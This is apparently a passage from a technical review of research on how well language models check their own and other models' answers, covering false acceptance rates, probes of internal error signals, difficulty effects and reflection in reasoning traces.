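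Davidson and colleagues found the same order in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, using share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For older and less widely reported events, the models often failed at both answering and checking, or could check an answer but not give it. For recent, widely reported events, they managed both. The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers used the date and the subject as stand-ins for how often each fact appeared in the training data.

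Their results concern wrong answers that they constructed, not the models' own errors. A model may reject a random false cure but accept the one it would have named itself, as in the kidney and liver example. They also combine how often models accept right answers and reject wrong ones into one average, so the results don't show how often models accept wrong answers.

Another of their experiments separated the two abilities in the opposite direction. After a model had learned a fact, they trained it on sentences with a new answer in place of the old one. The model soon correctly gave only the new answer, but when asked to check both answers, it still accepted the outdated one as well. The training sentences never stated that the old answer had become false.

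Training on reasoning tasks can also improve answering without improving checking much. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares models trained only to produce solutions with models trained to check their own. Training on checking made even small models much better at verifying their own solutions, and better at judging other models' solutions. Training only on producing solutions improved checking slightly at best, and sometimes made it worse. If both abilities depended on exactly the same thing, improving one should have improved the other about as much.

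### Signals of error inside the model

Kumaran and colleagues study the partial overlap by examining the model's internals. They start from the argument, described earlier, that a model could never reject its own answer if its verdict were only a readout of its token probabilities. Using terms from research on human decisions, they call such a model a first-order system and one with a partly separate signal for evaluating answers a second-order system.

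The argument is too strong if it means that such a system has no reason to doubt any answer. The most probable answer may have a probability of only 20%, and a verifier could reject it for that reason alone. On Gemma's trivia answers, the average log-probability of the answer tokens predicted which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.76. Gemma's stated confidence, given on a ten-step scale when it first answered, did about equally well at 0.74. So the generation signal contains information about errors, but it can't rank a different answer higher.

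The stronger evidence is that the generation signal hardly predicts Gemma's verdicts on its wrong answers. To find a signal that does, Kumaran and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. At each position in the text, each of Gemma's layers holds 5,376 numbers, h₁ to h₅₃₇₆. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

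score = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₃₇₆h₅₃₇₆

Training chooses the constant b and the weights so that a high score goes with the verdict "Y" and a low score with "N". These weights are unrelated to the w in the covariance formula. Kumaran and colleagues split the data into five parts, trained the probe on four, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every part had been the test set. The activations came from the line break after the answer. The instruction to verify comes later, so it couldn't have influenced them, because the model computes each position only from the text before it.

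The table shows how well each signal predicted the verdict, measured by AUROC. The column for wrong answers shows how well each signal separates the errors Gemma will flag from those it will accept.

| Signal | All answers | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Combination of observable signals | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the line break | 0.99 | 0.96 |

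For all answers, the combination also includes whether the answer was right. One plot of the probe's scores on wrong answers gives a lower value of 0.89, which is still far above the values for the other signals. A classifier based on the words and lengths of the questions and answers reached only 0.56 on all answers, so the probe wasn't just relying on obvious features of the text.

These figures measure how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not how well Gemma detects errors. Gemma accepted about 69% of its wrong answers. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. When Gemma confidently accepts an error, the probe will usually predict that acceptance. So the probe shows that a judgment partly separate from the generation signal exists before anyone asks for it, but that judgment is often wrong too.

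Some evidence suggests that the activations also contain information about the right answer. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.61 which changes would be successful, while the observable signals were no better than chance. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the observable signals. These values are modest and apply only to errors that the model revised.

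Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the signal only reflects how hard the question is. They sampled 20 answers to each question and recorded the share that were right, an estimate of 1 − w(x). They then trained a second probe to predict this share. Its weights were almost at right angles to those of the verdict probe, with a cosine of 0.007. They take this to mean that the two signals are independent.

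The cosine doesn't establish that conclusion, because two sets of weights can be at right angles and still give correlated scores if the activations they multiply are correlated. A more convincing test in the same paper used the share of correct samples, the verdict, the stated confidence and the log-probability to predict whether Gemma would change its answer. Adding the verdict probe's score raised the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96. The probe therefore contains information about the particular answer that the difficulty of the question doesn't supply.

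All of these probe results are correlations, and a probe can read information that the model never uses. The intervention experiments found such cases. When Kumaran and colleagues blanked out the answer, restoring the line break brought back most of Gemma's ability to detect errors, and restoring the last token of the answer brought back all of it. Restoring either of two later positions brought back none, even though a probe could predict the verdict from each.

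Disabling positions in an otherwise normal run gave a consistent result. At one middle layer, disabling the last answer token reduced sensitivity from about 1.2 to 0.82. Disabling the line break as well reduced it to 0.31, although disabling the line break alone had no effect. The two positions therefore carry overlapping information that affects the verdict. But each may also carry a copy of the answer itself, so restoring one of them could work by giving later layers the answer to judge as well as by restoring a judgment already made.

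## Do models accept more false answers on harder problems?

The statement that checking gets worse on harder problems can mean any of three things:

- The false acceptance rate, F, rises, so a given wrong answer is more likely to pass.
- The true acceptance rate, T, falls, so the verifier recognises fewer of the right answers.
- Precision falls, so more of the accepted answers are wrong.

A verifier's precision can fall sharply even if it accepts correct and false answers at the same rates as before. People who use a verifier see only the answers it accepts, so they mostly notice the fall in precision and may conclude that the verifier has become more likely to accept a false answer.

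### When only the questions change

Precision depends on the generator's accuracy, a, as well as on T and F. The table uses the verifier from the first worked example (T = 0.98, F = 0.68) and varies only the accuracy.

| Generator's accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain (points) | False answers accepted per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 3 | 68 |
| 60% | 68% | 8 | 272 |
| 30% | 38% | 8 | 476 |
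| 10% | 14% | 4 | 612 |

When accuracy falls from 60% to 10%, precision falls from 68% to 14%, even though the verifier still accepts 68% of wrong answers. To keep precision at 68%, it would have to accept only about 5% of them.

The gain behaves differently. Subtracting a from the formula for precision gives

verifier gain = a(1 − a)(T − F) / (aT + (1 − a)F)

The factor a(1 − a) is small on very hard questions, where the verifier has few right answers to pick out, and on very easy ones, where it has few wrong answers to remove. Lu and colleagues found that easier tasks tended to benefit more from checking by other models, though not necessarily from self-verification. Because gain depends on both the generator's accuracy and the verifier's two rates, this result doesn't show whether verifiers judged better on the easier tasks.

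### Measuring the two rates separately

Zhou and colleagues measured T and F at different levels of difficulty. They used 12 benchmarks: eight in mathematics (2,347 problems, from school exercises to competitions), one of college-level knowledge questions with up to ten options (1,196 problems), and three of reasoning in ordinary language (901 problems). Each of their 15 models acted as both generator and verifier.

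Every model wrote 64 solutions to every problem. The share of these that were right is the model's pass rate on that problem, and the difficulty of a problem is the average pass rate over all 15 models:

d(x) = [p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + p₁₅(x)] / 15

A high d(x) means the problem is easy. From each set of 64 solutions, the researchers took eight, with four right and four wrong where possible. Each verifier judged about 530,000 solutions. Only one in 15 was the verifier's own, so the results describe checking in general more than self-verification.

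Zhou and colleagues then sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. The verifiers recognised right answers less often as the problems got harder, in all three subject areas and across model families. How often they accepted false answers showed no clear trend. The results were similar when the researchers repeated the mathematics tests with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and when they gave one verifier two quite different prompts.

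The mix of generators also changes with difficulty, which makes both findings more surprising. Most right answers to the hardest problems come from the strongest models, and verifiers are slightly more likely to accept right answers from strong models, yet T fell as problems got harder. Most wrong answers to the easiest problems come from weak models, whose errors are easier to reject. That alone should make F lower on easy problems. Since F showed no clear trend, something else probably makes verifiers reject more of the wrong answers to hard problems.

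In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models revised their answers until they accepted one. On problems that took more attempts, they accepted a smaller share of right answers and flagged a larger share of wrong ones. Much of this apparent increase in strictness follows from grouping problems by the number of attempts. A model that accepts an answer after three correction attempts has made three rejections and one acceptance, while a model that accepts after one attempt has made one of each. The acceptance rate therefore has to fall as the number of attempts rises, even if the verifier's judgment is unrelated to difficulty.

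### Faulty reference solutions

Verifiers often check a candidate answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing the two answers. On hard problems, their own answer is more often wrong, so they reject correct candidates more often.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a probability problem that the 15 models solved in only 7.5% of attempts. Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the same colour, and the contents match only if he moves one of those two. The probability is therefore 2/6, or 1/3.

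A small Qwen model answered 1/3. GPT-4o, the verifier, also counted six possible choices and two favourable ones. It then wrote that Bob has to return one specific ball out of the six, gave the probability as 1/5, and rejected the solution, although 1/5 doesn't follow from either count.

The researchers sampled 5,000 right answers at each level of difficulty. Whenever GPT-4o rejected one, they had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's explanation to look for mistakes in GPT-4o's own solution. These mistakes became more common as the problems got harder, and on the hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained one. This analysis covers only rejections, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o made a mistake in its own solution but still accepted the right answer.

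A simplified verifier shows why this habit affects T much more than F. Suppose it always solves the problem itself and accepts a candidate only if the answers match. Let s be the chance that its own answer is right, and let m be the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are the same. Then

T = s

F = (1 − s)m

If answers can be any number, m might be 0.1. On an easy problem with s = 0.9, the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. On a hard problem with s = 0.2, it accepts 20% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones. T falls by 70 percentage points, while F rises by only 7. The verifier still rejects most wrong answers to the hard problem, but mainly because they differ from its own wrong answer.

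Real verifiers accept far more wrong answers than this, so they can't rely on matching alone. In the earlier prime-number example, Qwen2.5 72B followed the candidate's argument step by step and accepted its error. A verifier that sometimes compares answers and sometimes follows the argument could easily have a high F at every level of difficulty.

### Below chance on hard reasoning questions

On hard problems in ordinary-language reasoning, the verifiers' balanced accuracy fell below the 50% that a verifier would score by approving every answer. Zhou and colleagues again attribute this to verifiers solving the problem themselves and checking whether the answers match.

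Suppose a question has three options, and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It never accepts a right answer, so T is 0. There are two wrong options, so a wrong candidate matches the verifier's answer about half the time, and F is 50%. Balanced accuracy is then 25%. (The paper attributes the successful rejections to cases where the two wrong answers match. They happen when the answers differ, but the paper's figure of one half is right.)

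For k options, with wrong answers spread evenly, m is 1/(k − 1). Balanced accuracy is

½ [1 + s − (1 − s)/(k − 1)]

Balanced accuracy equals 50% when s = 1/k, so a matching verifier falls below chance exactly when it solves the question less often than guessing would. If s is 0, balanced accuracy is 25% with three options, 33% with four and 44% with ten, and it approaches 50% when the question is open-ended. This fits the data, where the verifiers fell below chance on the reasoning questions, which have three or four options, but not on the ten-option knowledge questions or the mathematics problems.

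Verifiers may accept false answers more often than they would if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. The hard group contains questions with an average pass rate below 30%. Random guessing on a three-option question would be right 33% of the time, so something must be drawing the models to a wrong option. If most of them favor the same wrong option, a generator and a verifier will usually both pick it, and the verifier will accept the error.

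### Better solvers on hard problems

Zhou and colleagues compared the share of attempts each model got right with its balanced accuracy as a verifier, within narrow bands of difficulty. On medium problems (average pass rates of 40% to 50%), better solvers were better verifiers, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems (10% to 30%), balanced accuracy in mathematics rose with solving ability at first but levelled off at about 65%, and in the other two subject areas it barely rose.

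A balanced accuracy of 65% means that T (the share of right answers accepted) exceeds F (the share of wrong answers accepted) by 30 points, but it doesn't determine either one. A strict verifier might accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, while a lenient one might accept 95% and 65%. If a generator is right 20% of the time, about 70% of the answers the strict verifier accepts are wrong, compared with about 73% for the lenient one.

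The levelling-off also limits what a developer gains by paying for a stronger verifier. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B each improved accuracy by 10 points or less on the hardest problems. Their gains were no better on the easiest problems, where there are few errors to remove.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a verifier needs a certain level of ability before its judgments become reliable, and that none of their models reached that level on the hard problems. That explanation fits the plateau, but solving ability isn't the only thing that limits verification. In the easiest band of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points.

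### Reasoning models

Two of the verifiers Zhou and colleagues tested did accept more wrong answers on harder problems, in all three subject areas. These were Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B in "thinking" mode, in which the models write a long chain of reasoning before they reply. Like the other verifiers, both also recognised fewer right answers on harder problems.

A plausible explanation is that long reasoning makes the verifier's own solution reliable on easy problems, which gives it a good basis for rejecting wrong answers, but helps less on hard problems. If so, F rises with difficulty because long reasoning has made it low on easy problems, and a reasoning model may still accept fewer false answers overall than an ordinary one.

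Two models from one family are weak evidence. But the leading systems of 2026 also reason at length, so these two verifiers may represent them better than the other 15 do.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

A problem that is hard on average may be easy for a particular verifier. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) instead compared a judge's verdicts on questions it had answered correctly with its verdicts on those it had got wrong. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and three human annotators marked each response.

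Five of the models then judged the responses. They could reason before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority of five attempts. The study measured agreement with the human annotators by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows κ for verdicts on single responses.

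| Judge | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it got wrong | Questions it got wrong, with an expert's answer to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

All five judges agreed less with the annotators on questions the judges themselves had got wrong, although the drop for Yi is too small to mean much. Most judges were close to chance on those questions.

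This doesn't show that they accepted more wrong answers, because κ depends on T, F and the share of responses that are right. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right responses and 40% of wrong ones. If 60% of responses are right, κ is 0.52. On harder questions, where only 30% are right, the same judge has a κ of 0.40. If it also accepts only 55% of right responses, κ falls to 0.13, even though it still accepts 40% of wrong ones. κ can therefore fall by more than GPT-4o's did without any increase in false acceptance.

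The last column shows that most of the drop comes from missing knowledge. It has the same questions and responses as the middle column, and therefore the same share of correct responses. Only the expert's answer is different, and with it every judge reached at least 0.56.

Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges their own answers as a reference. When GPT-4o chose between a right and a wrong response, its own answer raised κ from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered κ from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. This would be expected if a judge's own faulty solution misleads it, though Llama and Qwen did somewhat better with their own answers when judging single responses.

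This grouping used only one answer per question from each judge, so a question that a judge gets right half the time could fall into either group. That would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

Faulty reference answers can also distort results on hard problems. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 reference answers to the 40 added questions and corrected 15 that were wrong or had invalid reasoning. If a wrong reference answer goes uncorrected, the question will look hard because models that answer it correctly are marked wrong. A verifier that approves those correct answers will then appear to accept false ones. The benchmarks used by Zhou and colleagues may contain far fewer such errors, but any that remain will tend to fall in the hardest group.

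### Faults a model can't repair on its own

More recent models show a similar gap on a different task. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used 500 difficult requests with answers from OpenAI's o3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3 8B then tried to repair the faults, once without help and once with feedback that explained the solution.

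For the judging test, the researchers used cases where Qwen had repaired the fault with feedback but not without it. They showed both of Qwen's revisions to Gemini 3 Flash, which had to choose the better one or call a tie. Gemini chose the repaired version 87.7% of the time for faults it could also repair without feedback, and 72.2% of the time for faults it needed feedback to repair.

A subtle fault is harder both to repair and to notice, so the 15.5-point difference doesn't prove that being unable to repair a fault makes a model a worse judge of it. The 72.2% figure is based on at most 205 cases, and choosing between two revisions is easier than judging one answer alone.

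Another result suggests that the judges often had the knowledge they needed. When the researchers showed a judge the original answer next to the faulty version, it chose the original in 97% to 99% of cases for each type of fault. Those two texts differed in little besides the fault, whereas the revisions contained other changes around it. The researchers also found signs that the judge favoured improvements in style over corrections of substance. So a judge may fail on a difficult case because it misses the relevant detail, even if it would recognise the error once that detail stood out.

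Developers also use judges to estimate how often a new model is right. They can check a small sample by hand and use it to correct for the judge's errors. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, any such correction can at most halve the number of answers that must be checked by hand.

### When every attempt fails

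Some problems are so hard for a model that all its sampled answers are wrong. The verifier must then reject every answer to avoid an error, and even a strict verifier will often fail to do this when there are many answers. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers and its verdicts are independent, it will accept at least one of ten wrong answers about 40% of the time.

Verifier gain is zero when a verifier rejects all 64 solutions to a problem, because Zhou and colleagues used the generator's unaided pass rate as the result in that case. If all 64 solutions are wrong, a verifier that rejects them all therefore has the same gain as one that approves them all, though the difference matters a lot to someone who would rather have no answer than a false one.

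A run of failures doesn't prove the model can't solve the problem. With a pass rate of 1%, it would fail all 64 attempts about 53% of the time.

A model may also give the same wrong answer on every attempt, as with the self-consistent errors described earlier. Such errors create a problem for measuring difficulty without reference answers. In one of their additional tests, Zhou and colleagues sampled eight answers from Qwen2.5 3B and calculated

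difficulty = H / ln 8

where H is the entropy of the answers, the same measure of spread as in semantic entropy. The result is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if all eight differ. A problem on which the model repeats one wrong answer therefore counts as maximally easy. The main results held up with this measure, so such problems were probably not common enough to change the overall pattern. But a developer who used it to decide which answers need a closer check would skip the errors that a self-check is worst at catching.

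Verifiers make different kinds of mistakes on problems that are too hard for them. One that relies on its own solution may reject correct answers, while one that follows the candidate's argument may accept almost any answer. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of frontier mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 made the second mistake, labelling the overwhelming majority of steps as correct regardless of which model wrote them.

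### Difficulty for one model and difficulty on average

Suppose model A solves 90% of algebra problems and 10% of chemistry problems, while model B does the reverse. The pass rate averaged over the two models is 50% in both subjects, so a measure like d(x) gives all the problems the same difficulty. Suppose also that each model accepts 20% of wrong answers in its strong subject and 80% in its weak one.

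For each model, false acceptance rises from 20% to 80% as the problems become harder for that model. Average difficulty can't show this trend because it is the same for every problem. Model A accepts 50% of the two models' combined wrong answers, but 74% of its own, because 90% of its own errors are in chemistry, which is the harder subject for A.

Real models struggle with many of the same problems, so averaging will usually hide only part of such a trend. But averaging could still help explain why Zhou and colleagues found no clear trend in F, while the other two studies found that judges do worse on problems they can't solve themselves.

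The study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues shows that the difficulty of a case can depend on which model judges it. In cases where Qwen3 8B had needed feedback to repair the fault, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 68% for Qwen itself. In cases where Gemini 3 Flash had needed feedback, it chose correctly only about 54% of the time, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger model. Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore find Qwen's hard cases easy, but the faults that Gemini 3 Flash needed feedback to repair seem to be hard for both Gemini models.

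The reports may also conflict less than they appear, because they measure different things. Neither κ nor accuracy in choosing between two responses measures false acceptance alone. Krumdick and colleagues' results could come largely from judges failing to recognise right answers, which would agree with Zhou and colleagues' main finding.

One comparison suggests that a verifier's own ability isn't the whole explanation. On mathematics problems with an average pass rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3 32B was right in about 60% of its attempts and Qwen2.5 72B in about 40%, but as verifiers both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Either the wrong answers to such problems are harder to reject even for a model that can usually solve them, or Qwen3 32B didn't make full use of its ability when checking.

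## Do stronger models catch more of their own errors?

A stronger model is better than a weaker one at finding a given error, but it also makes different errors, which tend to be harder to find. The table shows an invented example in which two models each check their own and the other's wrong answers.

| | Weak model's errors accepted | Strong model's errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak model as verifier** | 40% | 80% |
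| **Strong model as verifier** | 20% | 60% |

The strong model is the better verifier, since it accepts 20 percentage points fewer of either model's errors. But in self-verification each model checks only its own errors, so replacing the weak model with the strong one raises the false acceptance rate from 40% to 60%. Neither model is biased toward its own errors here, because both accept the strong model's errors 40 points more often than the weak model's.

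A stronger model can accept fewer false answers overall even if it catches a smaller share of its own errors. Suppose a weak model gets half of the questions wrong and approves 40% of those errors, while a strong model gets a tenth wrong and approves 60%. Approved false answers then fall from 20% of all answers to 6%.

### Better generators make harder errors

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers, in every pairing. To compare the generators fairly, they used only problems on which every generator had given at least one wrong solution. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but 83% of those from Qwen3 32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern in all three subject areas.

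A weak generator can therefore gain more from having its answers checked than a strong one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap fell to 2.5 points, largely because GPT-4o could remove more of the smaller model's errors.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, found the same effect within one model family. GPT-4o mini checked the answers that Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters gave to school mathematics problems. It accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of the 14-billion-parameter model's (95% confidence interval 44% to 66%). The rates for the three largest models were too close to tell apart, so the rise seems to level off.

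Faulty reference answers could produce some of this rise, because a model that approves its own right answer is then recorded as accepting a false one. If the reference is wrong for 1% of the questions, those questions can account for at most 2% of the recorded errors of a model that is marked wrong half the time, but up to 20% for a model that is marked wrong 5% of the time. About half of the stronger model's recorded errors would have to be right answers to explain the whole increase from 12% to 55%. To explain the increase that Zhou and colleagues found, about three quarters would have to be right answers, which is much harder to believe.

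Rajput and colleagues also kept the generator fixed and changed the verifier. On harder mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted only 5% to 9%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong, and Rajput and colleagues say it achieved its low error rate by rejecting too much. The figures imply that, out of every 100 answers, GPT-4.1 rejected about 37 wrong ones and 9 right ones, so it rejected roughly 15% of the right answers. That is a real drawback, but it is small compared with the drop in false acceptance.

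### The errors that remain in larger models

The mix of errors also changes with model size. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine open-weight models, five from the Qwen2.5 series (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama series (1 to 70 billion). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, which vary from one sample to the next, but the number of self-consistent errors, which a model repeats every time, stayed level or rose slightly.

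Self-checks are worse at catching self-consistent errors, so this shift alone can raise the false acceptance rate. Suppose that on 1,000 questions a small model makes 200 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, while a large model makes 50 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors. Suppose also that both accept 43% of their inconsistent errors and 65% of their self-consistent ones, the rates estimated earlier for Llama 3.1 8B. The small model then accepts 151 of its 300 errors (50%), and the large model accepts about 87 of its 150 (58%).

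The number of self-consistent errors can stay level even if larger models make different ones. If a smaller model gives a wrong answer 80% of the time and a larger one gives the same answer 98% of the time, the error will probably move from the inconsistent group to the self-consistent one without any new mistake. Larger models may therefore correct some self-consistent errors while becoming more certain of other wrong answers.

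### Self-checks after reasoning training

Lu and colleagues compared how 21 models judge their own solutions and solutions from other model families. The more accurate a model was at solving problems, the more of its own wrong solutions it accepted. The trend was slightly reversed for solutions from other families.

They found a similar split when they compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training. The training improved the models' problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. When checking their own solutions, the trained models rejected fewer right ones but accepted more wrong ones, and their verifier gain fell. But they became substantially better at verifying solutions from other model families.

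Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards solutions that resemble the verifier's own reasoning, which training may strengthen. But the invented numbers in the table at the start of this section would produce both trends without that bias. Upgrading a model that checks other families' answers changes the verifier but leaves the errors much the same, whereas upgrading a model that checks its own answers changes both. Having the untrained and trained versions of a model judge each other's errors would help separate the two explanations.

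In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini may therefore have done worst on its own solutions because their errors were harder to find, rather than because it was biased in its own favour.

### Checking while solving

Lu and colleagues also suggest that self-verification adds little for models that already check their work while solving. To test this, they searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from self-verification, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something.

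Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, of which 60 contain a visible slip and 40 come from gaps in its knowledge. A check that catches 80% of the slips and 10% of the gaps will catch 52 errors. If the model corrects all of them, 12 slips and 36 gaps remain, and a second check of the same quality catches about 13 of those 48. The false acceptance rate rises from 48% to about 72%, although the quality of the check hasn't changed.

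A keyword search can't confirm this, because a model can write "wait" without finding or correcting an error. The four families also differ in many other ways, including the difficulty of the errors they make.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tracked the answers that reasoning models state while working through a problem. It used 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A separate language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer. Human raters checked 426 of these marks and agreed with 94%. The study counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

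Over 90% of the reflections ended with the model confirming its previous answer. Usually, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure is easy to misread because it is a share of all reflections, including the many that start from a right answer. If 90% of reflections start from a right answer and 1% of all reflections correct a wrong one, then 10% of the reflections that start from a wrong answer correct it.

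Another experiment by Kang and colleagues gives a rough estimate for Qwen3 8B. They trained a small detector to stop the model at its first answer and compared the results with those from the full trace.

| Problems | Accuracy when stopped at first answer | Accuracy with full trace | Net share of wrong first answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (easiest) | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| AIME 2025 (competition) | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
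| Average of five sets | 80.9% | 84.7% | 20% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. It probably overstates the repairs, because the detector sometimes treats an intermediate result as an answer and stops too early. Even so, about four fifths of the wrong first answers remained after the model finished reflecting, and the share was higher on the competition problems.

Training did little to improve self-correction. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on traces, varying the share that showed a wrong answer being corrected from 0% to 100%. Whatever the share, the chance that a wrong answer was followed by a right one stayed at about 5% to 6% for the Llama model and 4% to 5% for the Qwen model. They also compared two reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for right answers. The accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points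 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 for the 32-billion one, but the contribution of reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

These results are compatible with Lu and colleagues' explanation only if most of the useful checking happens before the first complete answer. A model might notice and correct an error halfway through a derivation, which Kang and colleagues don't count as reflection. Once the model has stated an answer, it usually approves that answer when it checks further.

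### Does the gain grow with pretraining?

An earlier study, *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict this. The researchers found that self-verification became more useful as pretraining compute increased. They tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had received no training after pretraining. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and scored them, and the researchers kept those with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

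However, this gap showed no clear trend with pretraining computation. The relative gap did grow. It divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible, so a gain from 40% to 43% counts as 5%, while a gain from 90% to 92% counts as 20%. The relative gap can therefore grow while the number of points gained shrinks.

It can even grow without any improvement in checking. Dividing the earlier formula for verifier gain by the room for improvement, 1 − a, gives

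relative gain = a(T − F) / (aT + (1 − a)F)

If the true and false acceptance rates, T and F, stay the same and T is larger than F, this rises with the generator's accuracy, a. The table uses T = 0.9 and F = 0.5.

| Generator's accuracy | Verifier gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 14.5 | 24% |
| 60% | 13.0 | 32% |
| 80% | 7.8 | 39% |
| 95% | 2.2 | 43% |

The relative gain can also rise when checking gets worse. If F goes up to 0.6 as accuracy increases from 40% to 80%, the relative gain still rises from 24% to 29%, while the gain in points falls from 14.5 to 5.7.

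Lu and colleagues propose that the two studies differ because Song and colleagues used older models. In Lu and colleagues' own tests, the older models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, gained more from self-verification than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did. The explanation is plausible, and their comparison of Qwen models before and after reasoning training suggests that the training matters too. But the choice of measure alone accounts for much of the conflict. The absolute gap, which is the closer match to verifier gain, didn't grow reliably even in the older models.

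Song and colleagues did find evidence that verifiers improve with size. Almost no kind of self-check helped the smallest models on mathematics, which under the formula can happen only if T was no higher than F. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen2 72B from about 9% to 26%, while smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing. With a fixed generator, a larger verifier increased the gap, and with a fixed verifier, a larger generator reduced it, as in the invented table.

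On factual questions, even the largest models gained less than one point. Gemma gained about 6 points on trivia, but that study measured the gain differently. To calculate their gap, Song and colleagues compare answers to the same question, so they can find a gain only if the model answers that question correctly sometimes but not always. Gemma's precision could also improve because the verifier discarded answers to questions on which the model did badly.

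Some newer models can still benefit from checking their own work. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on solutions it had written and approved itself. With eight attempts per problem and the strictest check, accuracy rose by 10.0 points on the 2026 AIME and by 6.7 on another mathematics competition. These gains include the effect of the extra training, so they don't measure verifier gain. But stricter checks generally helped, which suggests that Qwen3's verdicts on its own solutions carry some information about whether they are correct.

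### Choosing among eight attempts

*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, ICML 2026) tested two more recent models on 86 AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers that a program can grade exactly. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem and then chose one. GPT-5.4 mini wrote at least one correct solution for 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct one for only 41.9%.

GPT-5.4 mini had a right solution for 47 problems and chose one for 36 of them, or 77%. Jain reports that the model recovered 36% of its headroom. If headroom means the gap between single-attempt accuracy and the 54.7%, a single attempt was right about 35% of the time, and self-selection added only about 7 of the 20 percentage points available.

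Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43% of its headroom. Jain concludes that the gap widens as models become better generators, because the stronger of the two models had the larger absolute gap. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean worse selection. GPT-5.4 mini left about 13 points of headroom unused. A model that recovered 43% of 30 points of headroom would leave about 17 points unused, even though it selected better than GPT-5.4 mini.

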